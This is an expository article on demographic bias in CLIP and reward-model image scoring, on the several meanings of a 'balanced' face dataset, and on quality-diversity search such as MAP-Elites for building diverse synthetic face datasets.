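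Early audits looked at one or a few CLIP models and found many offensive associations. One of these, So-B-IT (2024), used a list of 374 terms. According to *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025), it found that CLIP disproportionately linked Muslim, Black and immigrant identities with toxic prompts.

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They used association tests, which compare two groups X and Y, such as European Americans and African Americans, by how close they lie to a set A of pleasant words or pictures and a set B of unpleasant ones. For each name, word or picture w that represents a group, they calculated

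s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

with the means taken over all a in A and all b in B. This is the two-prompt score again, averaged over many positive and negative examples. The size of the bias is

d = [mean s(x) − mean s(y)] / standard deviation of s

where the standard deviation covers both groups together. A d of 0.5 is therefore roughly the gap in the cut-off example above.

Running 26 tests on each model produced 3,406 results. About 79% of these pointed in the same direction as associations documented in people, and 70% had an effect size (d) of at least 0.2. Both figures include tests of harmless associations, such as flowers being more pleasant than insects, so they do not measure the rate of social bias. The comparison between models is more useful for choosing a scorer, because the training dataset was the best predictor of bias, while architecture made little difference.

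Filtering the training data for better performance tended to make bias worse. Some developers used a neural network to select image-text pairs, and Ghate and colleagues' regression linked one such filter to an increase of 0.61 in d. More accurate models also tended to have stronger associations of several kinds, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The researchers expected people to view women more positively than men, but in two of the test settings the more accurate models tended to favour men. A high benchmark score is therefore no reason to expect a model to score images fairly.

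An association between a group and unpleasant things could also lower that group's quality score, because "obscure, fake, or discolored" is negative wording. However, these tests measured pleasantness, which is not the same as image quality, and did not include prompts about photographs.

Much of CLIP's gender bias comes directly from its training data. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz et al., 2025) labelled the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people pictured in LAION-400M, a public dataset of web images and captions. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared disproportionately often with crime-related text. A linear model based only on how often each gender appeared with certain words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on this dataset. The rest could come from indirect associations,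 the training process or errors in the labels.

If the generator and CLIP were trained on similar web data, they are likely to share biases. CLIP may then score a generator's images highly for showing nearly all engineers as men, so it is not an independent check on the generator's bias. For OpenAI's original CLIP, this is an inference because its training data are not public.

*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* tested four multilingual CLIP models in ten languages and found that their bias depended on how much training text a language had, whether the language marks grammatical gender, and the model's design. Translating a prompt can therefore change which people's images score well.

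Biased associations matter for datasets only if they affect which images CLIP selects. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared associations in the vectors with image search results and found that the bias carried over, but the comparison does not fully establish that one caused the other. More direct evidence comes from cases where CLIP's scores changed the pictures themselves.

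### Doctors, good lighting and Beyoncé

Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, used CLIP to retrain a face generator from a text description alone. They kept one copy of StyleGAN2 fixed and trained another, giving both the same random vectors. The aim was for the pictures to change in the same direction as the text:

ΔT = E_T(target text) − E_T(source text)

ΔI = E_I(new image) − E_I(original image)

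loss = 1 − cos(ΔI, ΔT)

The retrained generator made mostly men when the target text was "doctor" and mostly women when it was "nurse", though neither prompt mentioned gender. The doctors also came to resemble David Tennant, who played the lead in the television series *Doctor Who*. Both effects arise because the direction that CLIP's text encoder gives for "doctor" includes whatever often accompanied the word online. Gal and colleagues showed example pictures but did not count the men and women, so the size of the shift is unknown.

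Prompts about image quality can have similar effects. Chang and colleagues tried several adjectives to improve their StyleGAN2 faces, and found that "well-lit" produced lighter skin as well as brighter pictures. "HD" added blurred points of light to the background, and "photorealistic" made faces look like illustrations, perhaps because people rarely call an ordinary photograph photorealistic. They reported no measurements of these effects. Brighter light also makes skin look lighter in real photographs, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was in the lighting and how much in the person. Either would leave a training dataset with fewer faces that look dark-skinned.

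A search can also find images that score well but look bad. Fontaine and Nikolaidis searched StyleGAN for images that matched "A photo of Beyonce", while varying how well they matched "A small child" and "A woman with long blonde hair". Only one run produced a collection without serious visual defects. In the others, the search moved far from the latent vectors on which StyleGAN normally works, and poor images with high CLIP scores replaced better ones found earlier. The same search for Jennifer Lopez, and a similar one for Elon Musk, produced collections of consistent quality.

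The failure did not show up in the scores, which averaged 74.95 for the best Beyoncé images and 76.02 for the best Lopez images. The searches also found images for almost the same share of the attribute combinations, 22.6% for Beyoncé and 23.4% for Lopez.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis raised the concern that CLIP may perform differently for celebrities of different ethnic backgrounds, but their results cannot establish this. They ran their main experiment, on Musk, five times. If they did the same for the others, four of five Beyoncé runs failed and none of the ten other runs did, which would be unlikely by chance. However, repeating a prompt gives more evidence only about that prompt. Comparing racial groups would have required many names from each group, and they tested only one Black woman and two other people.

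There are other possible explanations. StyleGAN had probably learned from few Black faces, so the search may have had to move further from the average face to find a likeness of Beyoncé. CLIP may also have learned from different numbers and kinds of pictures of each celebrity. The search for Musk had problems too, and discarded some images that looked better than those it kept. The case does show that a search can exploit CLIP's errors, and that people need to look at the images to notice.

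### Models trained to predict human preferences

Developers now often score generated images with reward models, which give each image a single number meant to reflect its quality, its fit to the prompt or how much people would like it. Many of these models build on CLIP. PickScore and HPS, for example, are versions of CLIP trained further on people's choices between images. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested PickScore, HPS, ImageReward, VQAScore, a predictor of aesthetic quality and CLIP itself in *Bias at the End of the Score* (April 2026).

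One part of the study compared the models' scores for sets of existing images that differ mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of white people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". VQAScore ranked white people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones. CLIP generally ranked Black people last, though its scores differed less between groups than those of HPS and ImageReward.

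Of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps between men's and women's scores, an average of 27.4 named a job. The gaps tended to follow US employment figures, with each gender scoring higher for the jobs it mostly holds. However, men also scored higher for a substantial number of jobs held mostly by women, while the reverse did not occur. Gaps were smaller when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces, which a dataset of plain portraits lacks. This suggests that the models rely less on gender when there is other evidence of the person's job.

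Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested what happens when a search adjusts a generator's input to raise these scores. They used three fast diffusion models and prompts that named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender. For each occupation, they searched for starting noise that would produce a person of a chosen race and gender, such as an Asian woman for "photo of a doctor". They then adjusted the noise over 100 steps to increase the score and checked whether the person's apparent race or gender had changed.

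| Scoring model | Non-white people who became white |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People who started out white nearly always stayed white. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, compared with more than 26% for CLIP. Human preference data therefore did not correct CLIP's bias here, and the two preference models in the table changed race far more often than plain CLIP did.

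These percentages should be read with some caution because Abdel Magid and colleagues also used CLIP to judge race and gender. They compared each generated face with the average CLIP vectors of real people who had reported their own race and gender. When the search was also raising a CLIP score, some apparent changes may have been changes in CLIP's vector rather than in the visible face. The starting images were also unusual. It took hundreds of steps to find noise that made the generator depart from its usual output, so almost any disturbance might have pushed the picture back towards a white doctor. However, non-white people mostly stayed non-white when the researchers lowered the scores instead, which suggests that the direction of the score mattered.

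Optimisation can increase sexual content as well as change race and gender. In a separate test with prompts such as "full body photo of a Black female holding a cellphone", the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men after optimising for PickScore. Counting the women in a dataset would not reveal this change.

### Do the metrics agree with people?

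In *Limitations of Face Image Generation*, Rosenberg, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP's measurements with human judgement on a synthetic face dataset designed to be balanced across eight groups (two sexes in each of four ethnicities). They made the faces by putting names into prompts for two versions of Stable Diffusion, then edited each face to look younger or older, smile, wear sunglasses or have facial hair.

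Participants in three surveys saw an original face next to its edited version and judged whether both showed the same person and whether the edit had worked. The researchers compared the first judgment with the similarity of the two images as measured by CLIP and by DINO, an image encoder trained without captions. They compared the second with a directional score like the one in StyleGAN-NADA, which measures whether the image changed in the same direction as its description. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the metric and the participants put the images in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

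| Faces | CLIP: same person | DINO: same person | CLIP: edit worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.147 | 0.107 | 0.128 |
| Celebrities, Realistic Vision | 0.197 | 0.122 | 0.348 |
| Invented names, Realistic Vision | 0.245 | 0.142 | 0.091 |

All these correlations are statistically significant, but they are too weak for the metrics to replace human ratings. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human ratings, since each pair of images received only about three. DINO did worse than CLIP on identity, so the problem is not specific to models trained on captions.

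Rosenberg and colleagues did not calculate the correlations separately for each group, so their results show that the metrics are unreliable, but not that they are biased. The edits, however, worked better for some groups than for others. Among the Realistic Vision celebrities, participants accepted 81% of the edits to Indian faces and 51% of those to white faces. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, acceptance ranged from 65% for Black faces to 80% for East Asian faces. A metric that barely tracks human judgement cannot reliably filter out the failed edits, so a dataset with equal numbers from each group could still have many more wrong labels for one group than for another.

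### Possible remedies

The easiest remedy is to write better prompts, though this mostly fixes problems that someone has already noticed. Chang and colleagues found that "A square or diamond with 4 edges" gave a smoother scale than "A square". They also replaced "young" and "old" with "in their 20s" and "in their 50s", because the vaguer words had produced children and very old people. To avoid effects like that of "well-lit", they recommend wording that asks for diversity, such as "an individual with diverse features". They did not test how much this phrase helps, and its effect depends on which pictures CLIP associates with "diverse".

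Example images can replace an ambiguous word. Gal and colleagues gave their method a few pictures of doctors or nurses of both sexes, which removed the gender shift and the resemblance to David Tennant. However, the generator could then copy other features of the examples, such as hair colour or facial expressions.

Using several encoders makes it harder for a search to exploit the quirks of one model. Gal and colleagues combined two versions of CLIP for large changes of shape, but to improve image quality rather than fairness. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest a related technique, which scores many randomly altered copies of an image and averages the results. Neither method removes a bias that all the scores share. Since the training data predict CLIP's bias much better than its architecture does, two CLIP models of different sizes trained on the same images are a poor safeguard. Encoders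 trained on different data should help more, but most large datasets are collected from the web and may share its biases.

Researchers are also trying to remove bias from CLIP's vectors. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* reports that FairPIVARA, a method applied to a Portuguese version of CLIP, cut four types of bias by as much as 98% without reducing accuracy. Newer work tries to find the parts of the network responsible for the bias, which could allow more precise corrections. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) splits the image encoder's output into contributions from its attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of a picture. It flags a head as encoding demographic information if a description of gender or age fits the head's output better than a description of a job or a visual feature.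 *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) looks for neurons linked to gender, age and race in CLIP and in the image encoders of newer models such as InternVL2 and LLaVA.

Debiased vectors work better for scoring quality than for measuring attributes. Removing skin-tone information from a vector prevents the quality score from favouring light skin, but it also makes the vector useless for placing a face on a skin-tone scale. Someone building a dataset could use debiased vectors for quality and ordinary ones for attributes, but this would leave the errors in the attribute scales. Debiasing also targets only the attributes someone has listed, so it would probably miss unexpected ones such as blurred lights in the background.

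Human checks are the most direct way to find out whether a score is wrong, but they are slow and expensive. Rosenberg and colleagues paid 85 participants $3.50 each to rate 600 pairs of images, or about 50 cents per pair. At that rate, checking 50,000 images would cost about $25,000. People also disagree. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the race of the same pictures, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, hardly better than their agreement with the automatic classifier. Maluleke and colleagues' study suggests that human raters can also be biased, since its raters preferred real photographs of white people.

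Checking a random sample of 200 images from each of eight groups costs about $800, much less than a full check, and gives a margin of error of at most seven percentage points for each group's error rate. The sample should include images that CLIP rejected as well as those it accepted, because if CLIP scores one group's images too low, the wrongly excluded images will be among the rejected ones.

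## Curated datasets and what it means for one to be balanced

Researchers use curated photograph datasets to train generators. They can also use them to define what a search should find, train the classifiers that label the results, and test a model trained on those results. Each use can introduce bias, even when a dataset's creators call it balanced.

### Landscapes that define a search

To define the search for hikers described earlier, Tjanaka and colleagues used 10,000 photographs from LHQ, a landscape dataset that Skorokhodov and colleagues published in 2021. Each photograph became a slot to be filled with the face of a hiker dressed for that landscape.

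The choice of photographs determines which hikers the search looks for. If 2,000 of the landscapes show snow and none shows a desert, snow gets 2,000 slots and nothing directs the search toward a hiker dressed for the desert. Coverage, the usual measure of success, is the share of slots that hold an image, so it can reach 100% even when the photographs include no deserts.

LHQ probably has gaps. Landscape photographs show the places that photographers visited and thought worth recording, which favours mountains and beaches over farmland, wetlands and the edges of cities. Photographs from countries where few people share them online are probably scarce too. Anyone who uses such a dataset to define a search can check for these gaps by sorting the photographs by terrain, climate and country. Sorting by terrain alone is not enough, because people dress differently for similar mountains in Peru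 and Switzerland.

### Datasets that train attribute classifiers

Chang and colleagues measured their results with classifiers trained on two other datasets. They trained the skin-tone, background and head-rotation classifiers on labels from IJB-C, a face recognition benchmark, and the age and gender classifiers on labels from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. By the classifiers' own estimates, only 10.9% of the faces in IJB-C have dark skin, so the skin-tone classifier had relatively few examples of dark-skinned faces, the group that mattered most.

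A comparison with human labels shows how much the results can depend on the classifier. In *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes*, Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021) had an experienced annotator use the Fitzpatrick scale to label the people in Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), a face recognition test set. Chang and colleagues ran their classifier on the same dataset, using the same scale.

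| Skin type in RFW | Human annotator | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Light (1–2) | about 12% | 46.9% |
| Mixed (3–4) | about 61% | 25.9% |
| Dark (5–6) | about 24% | 27.2% |

The annotator's figures are sums over subgroups and leave out the rarest 3% of the dataset. The two methods give roughly similar numbers of people with dark skin but use very different cutoffs for light skin. The low share of dark-skinned faces is therefore a safer finding than the classifier's ratio of seven light-skinned faces to one dark-skinned face in random StyleGAN2 images, which depends heavily on the cutoff.

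Test sets often get their labels from classifiers too. Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) groups people by race and gender using classifiers run on their names and pictures, according to *Automatic Face Understanding* (2021). In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023), Wu and Bowyer ran two age classifiers on about 1.2 million photographs. The classifiers disagreed on 70,000 of them, mostly about whether someone was young or middle-aged.

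### The makeup of common face datasets

Chang and colleagues also estimated the makeup of several widely used face datasets. CASIA-WebFace and BUPT-BalancedFace (BUPT) are used mainly for training, while LFW, AgeDB and RFW are test sets. The estimates are in percent and are subject to the classifier errors described above.

| Dataset | Light skin | Dark skin | Old | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
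| LFW | 72.7 | 8.5 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 24.0 |
| AgeDB | 92.6 | 0.7 | 77.1 | 55.9 | 42.8 |
| CelebA | 71.5 | 8.5 | 29.1 | 41.4 | 58.2 |
| IJB-C | 59.3 | 10.9 | 66.1 | 66.9 | 31.3 |
| CASIA-WebFace | 78.4 | 11.9 | 40.7 | 54.9 | 42.9 |
| RFW | 46.9 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 74.8 | 23.6 |
| BUPT | 52.6 | 26.1 | 46.6 | 67.4 | 30.1 |

A skewed test set can hide a model's failures. AgeDB was designed to test face recognition across ages, and almost none of its faces have dark skin. If a model's accuracy on dark-skinned faces fell by 20 percentage points, its overall accuracy on a test set with AgeDB's mix of skin tones would fall by only 0.14 points.

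RFW and BUPT were built to be racially diverse, but both contain far more men than women. In RFW the ratio is about three to one. This need not distort comparisons between races if the ratio is similar in every racial group. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced RFW, reports that gender, age and pose are distributed similarly across the dataset's four groups. Even so, a result for any group mostly describes the men in it.

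That matters if racial gaps are larger among women. Wu and Bowyer tested five face recognition models, and the best recognised 98.8% of matching pairs for white men and 96.8% for Asian men, a gap of 2.0 points. For women the figures were 95.8% and 90.0%, a gap of 5.8 points. A test with three men for every woman would show an overall gap between white and Asian people of 2.9 points, while a test with equal numbers would show 3.9. RFW's users cannot easily separate results for men and women because, as *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models* (2022) notes, the dataset has no gender labels.

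### RFW's race labels and skin tone

Wang and colleagues took RFW's images from MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and sorted the people into four groups of about 3,000. They selected Asian and Indian people by the nationality listed in Freebase, an online database. For the Caucasian and African groups, they used Face++, a commercial face analysis service, and kept a person only if Face++ assigned the same race to most of that person's pictures. They then manually checked some of the images with low confidence scores.

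The labels therefore mix citizenship with appearance. Selection by nationality leaves an American of Chinese descent out of the Asian group. The Face++ rule probably removed people whose appearance the software could not classify clearly, including some of mixed ancestry, so the Caucasian and African groups may look more distinct than the populations they represent. A few people also ended up in more than one group. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) corrected these cases before using RFW, which remains a common fairness test.

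Chang and colleagues wanted to compare accuracy by skin tone but knew of no public face dataset that was balanced and labelled by skin tone. They instead treated RFW's Caucasian group as light-skinned and its African group as dark-skinned, and acknowledged that the underlying labels were flawed. This substitution leaves out the Asian and Indian groups, which make up half the dataset and probably include most of its people with intermediate skin tones. It also hides variation in skin tone within the two remaining groups.

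Differences in accuracy that are attributed to skin tone may come from other features. Yucer and colleagues tested a face recognition model on subgroups of RFW defined by skin type, eyelids, nose, lips and hair. Average accuracy was 92.6% for subgroups with skin types 1 and 2 and 87.0% for those with types 5 and 6, a gap of 5.6 points. The gap was almost as large between two of the biggest subgroups, which differed in only one of these features, eyelid type. Both had skin types 3 and 4, small lips, narrow noses and straight hair, but accuracy was 96.5% for people without monolid eyes and 91.7% for people with them. A gap between RFW's African and Caucasian groups is therefore evidence of unequal performance, but not that skin tone caused it.

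### Four meanings of "balanced"

People use the word "balanced" for at least four different properties, and a dataset can have one without the others.

| Meaning | What must hold | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Equal group counts | Every group has the same number of people or images | Measuring each group's accuracy with similar precision |
| Even spread over chosen measures | Images are spread evenly along scales such as age or skin tone | Training or testing across a whole range, including rare combinations |
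| Independence of label and attribute | Every label has the same mix of the attribute | Training a classifier that should ignore the attribute |
| Match to a real population | Shares equal those among the people the model will serve | Estimating the overall error rate in use |

Equal counts are the easiest kind of balance to arrange, but they leave many other differences between groups uncontrolled. BUPT has 7,000 people of each race, but its pictures of them are not equally informative. *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2* (2023) notes that the Indian subset differs in the number of images per person, and *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) found that Indian and Asian faces fill a different share of the picture from African and Caucasian ones.

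Wu and Bowyer argue that equal counts are not even necessary for a fair test of one-to-one matching, where a model decides whether two pictures show the same person. They drew samples of 200, 100 and 50 people from each of eight groups, with 15, 20 and 25 images per person, and the distributions of similarity scores barely changed. Pose, brightness and image quality had much more influence. (For searches that look for one face in a large database, the number of people does matter.)

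To show the effect, they built a test set from VGGFace2, the same source that BFW uses, keeping only well-lit, frontal pictures of good quality. Their set has 3,631 white men and only 188 Black women, whereas BFW has 100 people in every group. They set the matching threshold so that white men had the same rate of false matches in both sets. False matches were 53 times as common among Asian women as among white men in BFW, and 16 times as common in their set. Differences in the pictures therefore probably caused much of the apparent gap in BFW, but a large gap remained.

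An even spread is a stricter requirement than equal counts when an attribute is a matter of degree. A dataset with equal numbers of people under and over 40 could consist entirely of people aged 39 and 41. The search by Chang and colleagues is designed to produce an even spread over four scales at once, so that it also finds combinations such as old, dark-skinned people with long hair. This makes extremes more common than they are among real people.

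In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to ethnicity. They scored how strongly each face resembled each of four ethnic groups and averaged the scores over each person's pictures. In one version of the method, they then repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring person from whichever group had the lowest average. This made the groups unequal in size, but models trained on the remaining data were fairer and more accurate than models trained on datasets with the same number of people removed at random. However, the method discards people who do not fit neatly into one category, and a test with four separate groups would not show how well the model works for them.

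A test set that matches the population of users measures how accurate a system will be in use. Suppose that 90% of users belong to group A and 10% to group B, and that the system is right for 98% of A and 88% of B. Its accuracy in use is 97%, but a test with equal numbers from each group gives 93%. A company that wants to know how many errors to expect needs the 97% figure, which it can also calculate from the equal-count test by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of users. But a test that copies the population may contain too few people from group B to measure their accuracy. For training, BUPT-GlobalFace, a companion to BUPT, follows the world's demographic proportions. Chang and colleagues warn that their method may not suit tasks that need proportionate data.

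### Why equal colours and shapes are not enough

Independence is the kind of balance that matters most for spurious correlations. The following table shows the 98% pattern from Chang and colleagues' coloured shapes applied to 1,000 images.

| | Red | Blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Squares | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Each colour and each shape makes up half the images, but colour alone still predicts shape 98% of the time.

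Information theory offers a way to measure the two properties separately. In *Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition*, Li and Abd-Almageed (2021) use entropy to assess how uneven an attribute is in a dataset, and mutual information to assess how much a model's internal representation reveals about it. The same quantities can be calculated for colour C and shape S:

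H(C) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

I(C; S) = Σ p(c, s) log₂ [p(c, s) / (p(c) p(s))]

Here p(c) is the share of images with colour c, and p(c, s) is the share with both colour c and shape s. The entropy of colour is 1 bit, the maximum for two colours, so the colours are evenly split. The mutual information is 0.98 × log₂ 1.96 + 0.02 × log₂ 0.04, or about 0.86 bits. Colour therefore provides 86% of the information needed to know the shape, compared with none if the two were independent.

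For a two-by-two table like this one, colour and shape are independent when

red triangles × blue squares = blue triangles × red squares

The left side is now 490 × 490 = 240,100 and the right side is 10 × 10 = 100. Adding 480 blue triangles and 480 red squares brings all four groups to 490 and removes the link, but nearly doubles the dataset, to 1,960 images. Adding only blue triangles would also work, but it would take 24,000 of them, and triangles would then far outnumber squares. Deleting images would also remove the link, but would leave only 10 of each kind, or 40 in total.

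Adding a balanced set to the biased one reduces the bias but does not remove it. With 250 extra images of every kind, the dataset has 740 red triangles, 740 blue squares and 260 of each rare kind, and colour still predicts shape 74% of the time. Even 10,000 extra images of every kind leave the figure slightly above 50%. Adding only the rare combinations takes the fewest images, but the new images need to be varied. Copying each of the ten blue triangles and ten red squares 48 times would balance the counts, but the classifier could memorise those 20 pictures.

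Two attributes can be independent even when their values are not equally common. A dataset with 450 red triangles, 450 red squares, 50 blue triangles and 50 blue squares is 90% red, but knowing a shape's colour doesn't help predict whether it is a triangle or a square. The dataset would be a poor source of blue shapes, but a classifier trained on it would not learn to use colour as a shortcut. An even spread over every combination of colour and shape gives both equal numbers and independence, though only for the attributes that someone chose to include. If all the blue triangles added to even out the dataset were small, size could become a new shortcut.

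### Consent-based test sets

Another problem with RFW is that its images come from MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft withdrew that dataset because of privacy violations (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022), though datasets derived from it still circulate. The people pictured never agreed to take part in a test. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) at Sony AI compared 27 datasets that researchers have used to test fairness. Their creators had withdrawn seven, and only four of the 27 included any mention of consent.

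Xiang and colleagues built an alternative, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people gave explicit consent, were paid, and can have their images removed. They reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, which avoids most of the guesswork behind RFW's labels. Earlier consent-based datasets cover fewer places. The first version of Casual Conversations, a video dataset, comes entirely from North America, and the second includes no one from Africa or Europe.

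FHIBE is diverse, but it is not balanced in every sense above. Sony asked for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but did not get them. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that it has too many young people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people and people with lighter skin. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe. Participants had to pass a short English test, and residents of mainland China and four US states, including California and Texas, could not take part. Combining age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, which is too few to measure most groups reliably.

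The detailed labels are still useful for finding out why test sets disagree. Person detectors were more accurate for people with darker skin when tested on FHIBE, but more accurate for people with lighter skin when tested on FACET, an earlier dataset collected without consent. Xiang and colleagues found that accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible. For one detector, the difference between skin tones in FHIBE was no longer statistically significant among images showing most of the body. They also found larger gaps when they grouped people by both skin tone and ancestry than by either alone, which is another reason not to treat RFW's race labels as skin tones. However, smaller groups tend to produce more extreme results by chance.

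Tests on FHIBE also showed that CLIP was more likely to classify a scene as rural when the person in it had African or Asian ancestry. A search that uses CLIP to match faces with landscapes, such as the search for hikers, could therefore sort people by ancestry even though the landscape photographs have no ancestry labels.

Collecting images with consent is expensive. Sony spent about $308,500 to collect 28,703 images for FHIBE, or $10.75 per image collected and about $30 per image released. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost another $450,000, not counting the researchers' time. The images are also less varied than those from the web, with people usually close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. On many tasks, models scored better on FHIBE than on test sets collected from the web, so its accuracy figures may overestimate how well models handle difficult real-world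 images.

FHIBE's terms allow its use only for evaluation and for developing tools that detect or reduce bias, and they forbid inferring a person's gender or race from the images. It can therefore replace RFW for testing the final model, but it cannot replace CelebA for training gender classifiers.

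## How quality-diversity search builds an image dataset

A generator rarely produces faces from underrepresented groups when given random inputs, but it can often produce them from the right inputs, which search algorithms look for.

### Why random sampling is inefficient

The obvious way to get faces that a generator rarely produces is to generate images at random and keep the useful ones, but this takes many attempts. In *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2*, Jain, Memon and Togelius generated 10,000 random faces and ran a race classifier on them. More than 6,500 were labelled as white, 171 as Black and 26 as Indian. At these rates, getting 1,000 Black faces would take about 58,000 attempts, and getting 1,000 Indian faces about 385,000.

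Combinations of attributes are rarer still. Chang and colleagues measured how often individual attributes appear in random StyleGAN2 images. If the attributes occurred independently at those rates, about one image in 55 would show an old, dark-skinned woman, and fewer would show one with long hair.

Random sampling also makes no use of earlier results. Vectors close together in the latent space usually produce similar faces, so searching near one rare face is a good way to find more. However, the new faces may resemble the first too closely, whereas faces drawn at random are independent of each other.

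### Expanding outwards from one face

The search by Jain and colleagues samples at random only until the classifier assigns one face to the target group, then puts that face's vector in a queue. The search takes the next vector from the queue, generates its face and runs the classifier on it. If the classifier accepts the face, the search saves it, makes copies of its vector and changes the numbers in each copy by random amounts within a fixed range. A copy joins the queue only if it is further from the starting vector than the vector it was copied from, which pushes the search outwards. If the classifier rejects the face, the search goes no further in that direction.

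The table shows how many minutes each method took to produce 1,000 faces.

| Group | Random sampling | Outward search | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 844 | 17 | 49 times |
| Indian | 752 | 31 | 24 times |
| Middle Eastern | 171 | 23 | 7 times |
| Latino Hispanic | 124 | 21 | 6 times |
| Asian | 119 | 17 | 7 times |
| White | 21 | 14 | 1.5 times |

Jain and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 200 times for Indian and Black faces, but their timings give only 24 times for Indian faces and 49 times for Black faces. The random-sampling time for Indian faces also looks too short, since Black faces were more than six times as common as Indian faces in the sample of 10,000. The search is still much faster than random sampling. At the measured rates, it would generate 50,000 Black faces in about 14 hours, compared with 29 days. Jain and colleagues produced 50,000 identities for each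 of the six groups, with 45 images of each identity, or 13.5 million images in total.

The search works in both of StyleGAN2's latent spaces, z and w. Searching z gave better images but less variety than searching w. In w, the search could leave the region that produces proper faces, so the team added a face detector. After more than 500 rounds from one starting point in w, the new faces began to look alike, so the team had to limit the length of each search.

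The method depends on the race classifier, which Jain and colleagues treat as perfect. They expect few mistakes because the search continues in a direction only while the classifier keeps accepting faces there. That argument works for isolated errors, but systematic errors can let a whole region of wrongly labelled faces into the dataset.

A yes-or-no test for race also leaves every other attribute uncontrolled. For example, the Black faces could be nearly all young, and the algorithm would not correct this. Quality-diversity search handles several attributes at once and compares the images by quality.

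### The quality-diversity problem

A quality-diversity search needs an objective and a set of measures. The objective f(θ) is a number that rates the image made from the latent vector θ, for example by its fit to a prompt. The measures m(θ) are k numbers that describe the image, such as its skin tone and age. If S is the set of all values that the measures can take, the problem is:

for every s in S, find the θ with m(θ) = s that has the highest f(θ)

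An ordinary optimiser looks for a single best image. Tjanaka and colleagues give the example of the prompt "a photo of a hiker", for which it returns one hiker, although hikers look very different depending on the place and season. A quality-diversity search with age and warmth of clothing as measures instead looks for hikers of every age dressed for every temperature.

Since S usually contains infinitely many values, algorithms divide it into M cells and keep one image in each. The collection of cells is the archive. The goal is then to maximise

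f(θ₁) + f(θ₂) + … + f(θ_M)

where θᵢ is the vector stored in cell i, and an empty cell adds nothing. This sum is the QD score. Suppose the objective runs from 0 to 1. Improving a stored image from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.1 to the score, while putting a mediocre image of 0.5 into an empty cell adds 0.5. A rare combination of attributes therefore counts as much as a common one, however seldom the generator produces it by chance.

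Some earlier methods tried to get varied images by pushing their latent vectors apart. Chang and colleagues object that distant vectors can still produce similar images because of mode collapse. Distance also does not correspond to any particular attribute, so the images may vary in background when the dataset needs variety in skin tone.

### MAP-Elites

Most current methods build on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune published in 2015. A simple version works as follows.

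1. Generate images from some random vectors and put each image in the cell that matches its measures.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and copy its vector θ.
3. Add random noise to get a new vector, θ′ = θ + σN(0, I), where σ sets the size of the change and N(0, I) is a list of independent, normally distributed random numbers.
4. Generate the image for θ′ and compute its objective and measures.
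5. Find the matching cell. If it is empty or holds an image with a lower objective, store the new image there. Otherwise discard the new image.
6. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the measures are skin tone and age, each divided into ten ranges, which gives 100 cells. A changed copy of the vector for a 40-year-old's face might produce someone who looks 50. If the cell for that skin tone and age is empty, the new face goes in even if it is blurred, and a sharper face that lands there later will replace it. Step 2 gives every occupied cell the same chance of being chosen, so the only dark-skinned face in the archive is as likely to be the next starting point as any one of the light-skinned faces.

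MAP-Elites adds noise with no preferred direction, which is a weakness in a large space. Chang and colleagues search an enlarged w space with a separate list of 512 numbers for each of StyleGAN2's 18 layers, or 9,216 numbers in all. A random step there typically moves only about 1/96 of its length in any given direction, such as the one that makes a face look older. A variant of MAP-Elites adds a random step along the line between two stored vectors, which helps if the best images lie in the same part of the latent space.

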